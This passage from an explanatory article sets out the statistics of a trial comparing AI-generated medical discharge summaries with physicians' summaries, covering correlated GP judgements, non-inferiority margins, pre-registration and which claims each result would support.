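The figure of 784 assumes that every comparison is independent, but in this test five GPs judge each case. If the physician forgot to mention a new blood thinner, all five are likely to choose the model's summary, and the fifth verdict adds little to the first four. With *m* judgements per case and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the testers have to multiply the number of comparisons by:

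1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With five judgements per case and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the test needs about 1,725 comparisons, or 345 cases with five GPs each.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but one of Miller's examples gives a similar figure. MGSM, a mathematics test for language models, asks each of 250 questions in ten languages. Miller found that the standard error was 1.88 times as large once he allowed for the ten versions of each question. The factor above applies to the square of the standard error, so here it is 1.88², or about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same adjustment tripled the standard error. The correlation between physicians' verdicts may be different, so a pilot with about 50 cases would be a better guide.

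With one GP per case, 784 judgements would be enough, but the testers would have to prepare 784 cases. Using five GPs per case makes sense if each case takes a lot of work to prepare, for example because somebody has to remove patients' names from long records. At a correlation of 0.3, however, the test would need at least about 235 cases, no matter how many GPs graded each one.

Verdicts by the same GP may also be correlated, because some GPs may like short summaries and others may not. Even a correlation of 0.02 matters if each GP judges many pairs. With 25 GPs judging 69 pairs each, it would add 68 × 0.02, or 1.36, to the factor of 2.2. With 115 GPs judging 15 pairs each, it would add only 0.28, raising the total needed from 1,725 comparisons to about 1,945. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes calculators for such problems.

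### Why a tie does not prove equality

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so a company that wants this result has a reason to keep its study small. Suppose the company runs only 40 comparisons and its model wins 18, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 30% to 60%. The company could announce that it had found no significant difference from physicians, even though GPs might prefer the physicians' summaries by more than two to one.

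Published studies are more careful than that, but some still treat the failure to find a difference as evidence of similarity. Mehri and colleagues call the two kinds of summary comparable in quality, partly because their total scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.34). Yet both raters would have trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in only 85.3%. In the San Francisco study, the average quality scores were 3.67 for the model and 3.77 for physicians on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.21). That result is compatible with anything from a deficit of about a quarter of a point for the model to a slight lead, and the *p*-value does not show whether a quarter of a point matters medically.

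A non-inferiority test makes the company show that its model is not worse by more than a stated amount, called the margin. Here the margin for the graded part is five points below an even split, so the whole confidence interval has to lie above 45%. The arithmetic is the same as before. If the true win rate is 50%, the test has an 80% chance of ruling out 45% with 784 independent comparisons, or 1,725 after the correction for repeated judgements. With that many, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the observed rate:

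| Observed win rate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51.5% to 58.5% | Better than the physicians |
| 49% | 45.5% to 52.5% | Non-inferior |
| 47% | 43.5% to 50.5% | Undecided |
| 46% | 42.5% to 49.5% | Worse, perhaps by more than the margin |

With a result of 47%, an ordinary test would find no significant difference from an even split, and many readers would take that as evidence of equality. The non-inferiority test is correctly inconclusive.

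In the emergency department trial, for example, families understood the two kinds of document about equally well, with a difference of −0.01 and an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as these figures suggest, a hospital that would accept a loss of up to 0.10 could not yet call the AI-assisted documents non-inferior.

Somebody has to choose the margin, and a generous one makes the test easy to pass. For the patient outcome, a margin of five points would permit the model to harm the treatment of one extra patient in 20. The protocol uses three points, which is still about one in 33. If 20% of patients take a medicine wrongly after an ordinary summary, the number needed in each group is:

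2.8² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,788

That makes 5,576 patients in all, which would take a hospital enrolling 300 a week about 19 weeks. A margin of two points would require more than 12,500 patients. Patients and GPs bear the risk, so they should help set the margin before anyone has seen a result.

In a non-inferiority trial, unlike an ordinary one, anything that makes the two groups more alike helps the company. If the checking physicians rewrote every AI summary from scratch, patients would do equally well whatever the model had written. In the emergency department trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. The testers therefore also report patient outcomes for the summaries that checkers left unchanged, although this comparison is less fair because checkers may leave the simplest cases alone.

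### Fixing the analysis in advance

The Kyoto trial shows that statistical significance can depend on the choice of analysis. Physicians who started from an AI draft finished a discharge summary about 59 seconds sooner on average. This saving was not significant in Takayama and colleagues' main analysis, which accounted for each physician having written six summaries (*p* = 0.18), but it was significant in a second analysis that treated the summaries as independent (*p* = 0.047). For referral letters, which took longer with AI, the *p*-values were 0.08 and 0.002, respectively. The researchers say they fixed their plan before enrolling anyone, and they rightly gave priority to the stricter analysis. But they registered the trial in September 2025, six months after it ended, so readers cannot confirm from the public record that the plan came first. Mehri and colleagues registered their study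 in advance, but in a hospital registry that outsiders cannot read.

The testers should therefore post the whole plan in a public registry before the first GP sees a pair. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current checklist for reporting randomised trials. It has 30 items and covers reporting only, but it works well as a list of decisions to make in advance:

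- the primary and secondary outcomes, including how and when the testers will measure each one
- whether the trial tests for superiority or non-inferiority
- the assumptions behind the sample size, here including the correlation of 0.3
- who is blind, and how the testers achieve this
- which patients and comparisons the analysis includes, and what happens to missing data

Afterwards, the report should give the size of each effect with its confidence interval and explain any change to the plan. Hopewell and colleagues have not yet updated the separate checklists for non-inferiority trials and for trials that randomise whole groups, so they recommend the existing versions for now.

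Guidance for AI evaluations is newer and mostly concerns automated benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 2026. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score, allowing for related questions, and analysing the differences between two models question by question. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models that also estimate each item's difficulty. A statistical model of that type suits this protocol because it can allow for differences between cases and between GPs at once.

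### What each result would permit

The plan should also state what the company may say after each likely result, because everyone will find it harder to agree on this once they know the outcome.

| Result | What one may say | What one may not say |
|---|---|---|
| The model wins 56% of blind pairs but 44% with correct labels | GPs prefer its summaries when they do not know the source | That GPs will welcome the summaries in practice |
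| The model wins 50% of blind pairs, and GPs guess the source no better than chance | Its summaries are non-inferior in GPs' judgement | That they are equal in every respect, or safe |
| The model wins 50%, but GPs identify its summary 75% of the time | GPs who often recognised the source were evenly divided | That the texts are equally good, unless the labelled pairs show little bias |
| The model wins 47%, with an interval that includes both 45% and 50% | The test did not settle the question | That there is no difference |
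| The model wins 56%, but 25% of its patients take a medicine wrongly, compared with 20% | GPs like the summaries, and patients do worse with them | That the summaries are as good as physicians' |
| The model wins 40%, but its patients do as well as the others | With a physician's check, the summaries are non-inferior on medicines | That GPs find them as good |
| GPs miss half of the planted errors | The graded part failed as a test | Anything about the model's quality from the win rate |

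AI summaries could earn good grades and still lead to poor patient outcomes. Reviewers in San Francisco found the AI summaries more concise and coherent than the physicians', but less comprehensive. They also gave the AI summaries a higher average score for potential harm, although both averages were below 1 on a scale from 0 to 7. A GP comparing two summaries might well choose the one that reads better and not notice that it omits an instruction to stop a drug. If patient outcomes are poor, the company's claim has failed on its primary outcome, even if the AI summaries have a higher win rate.
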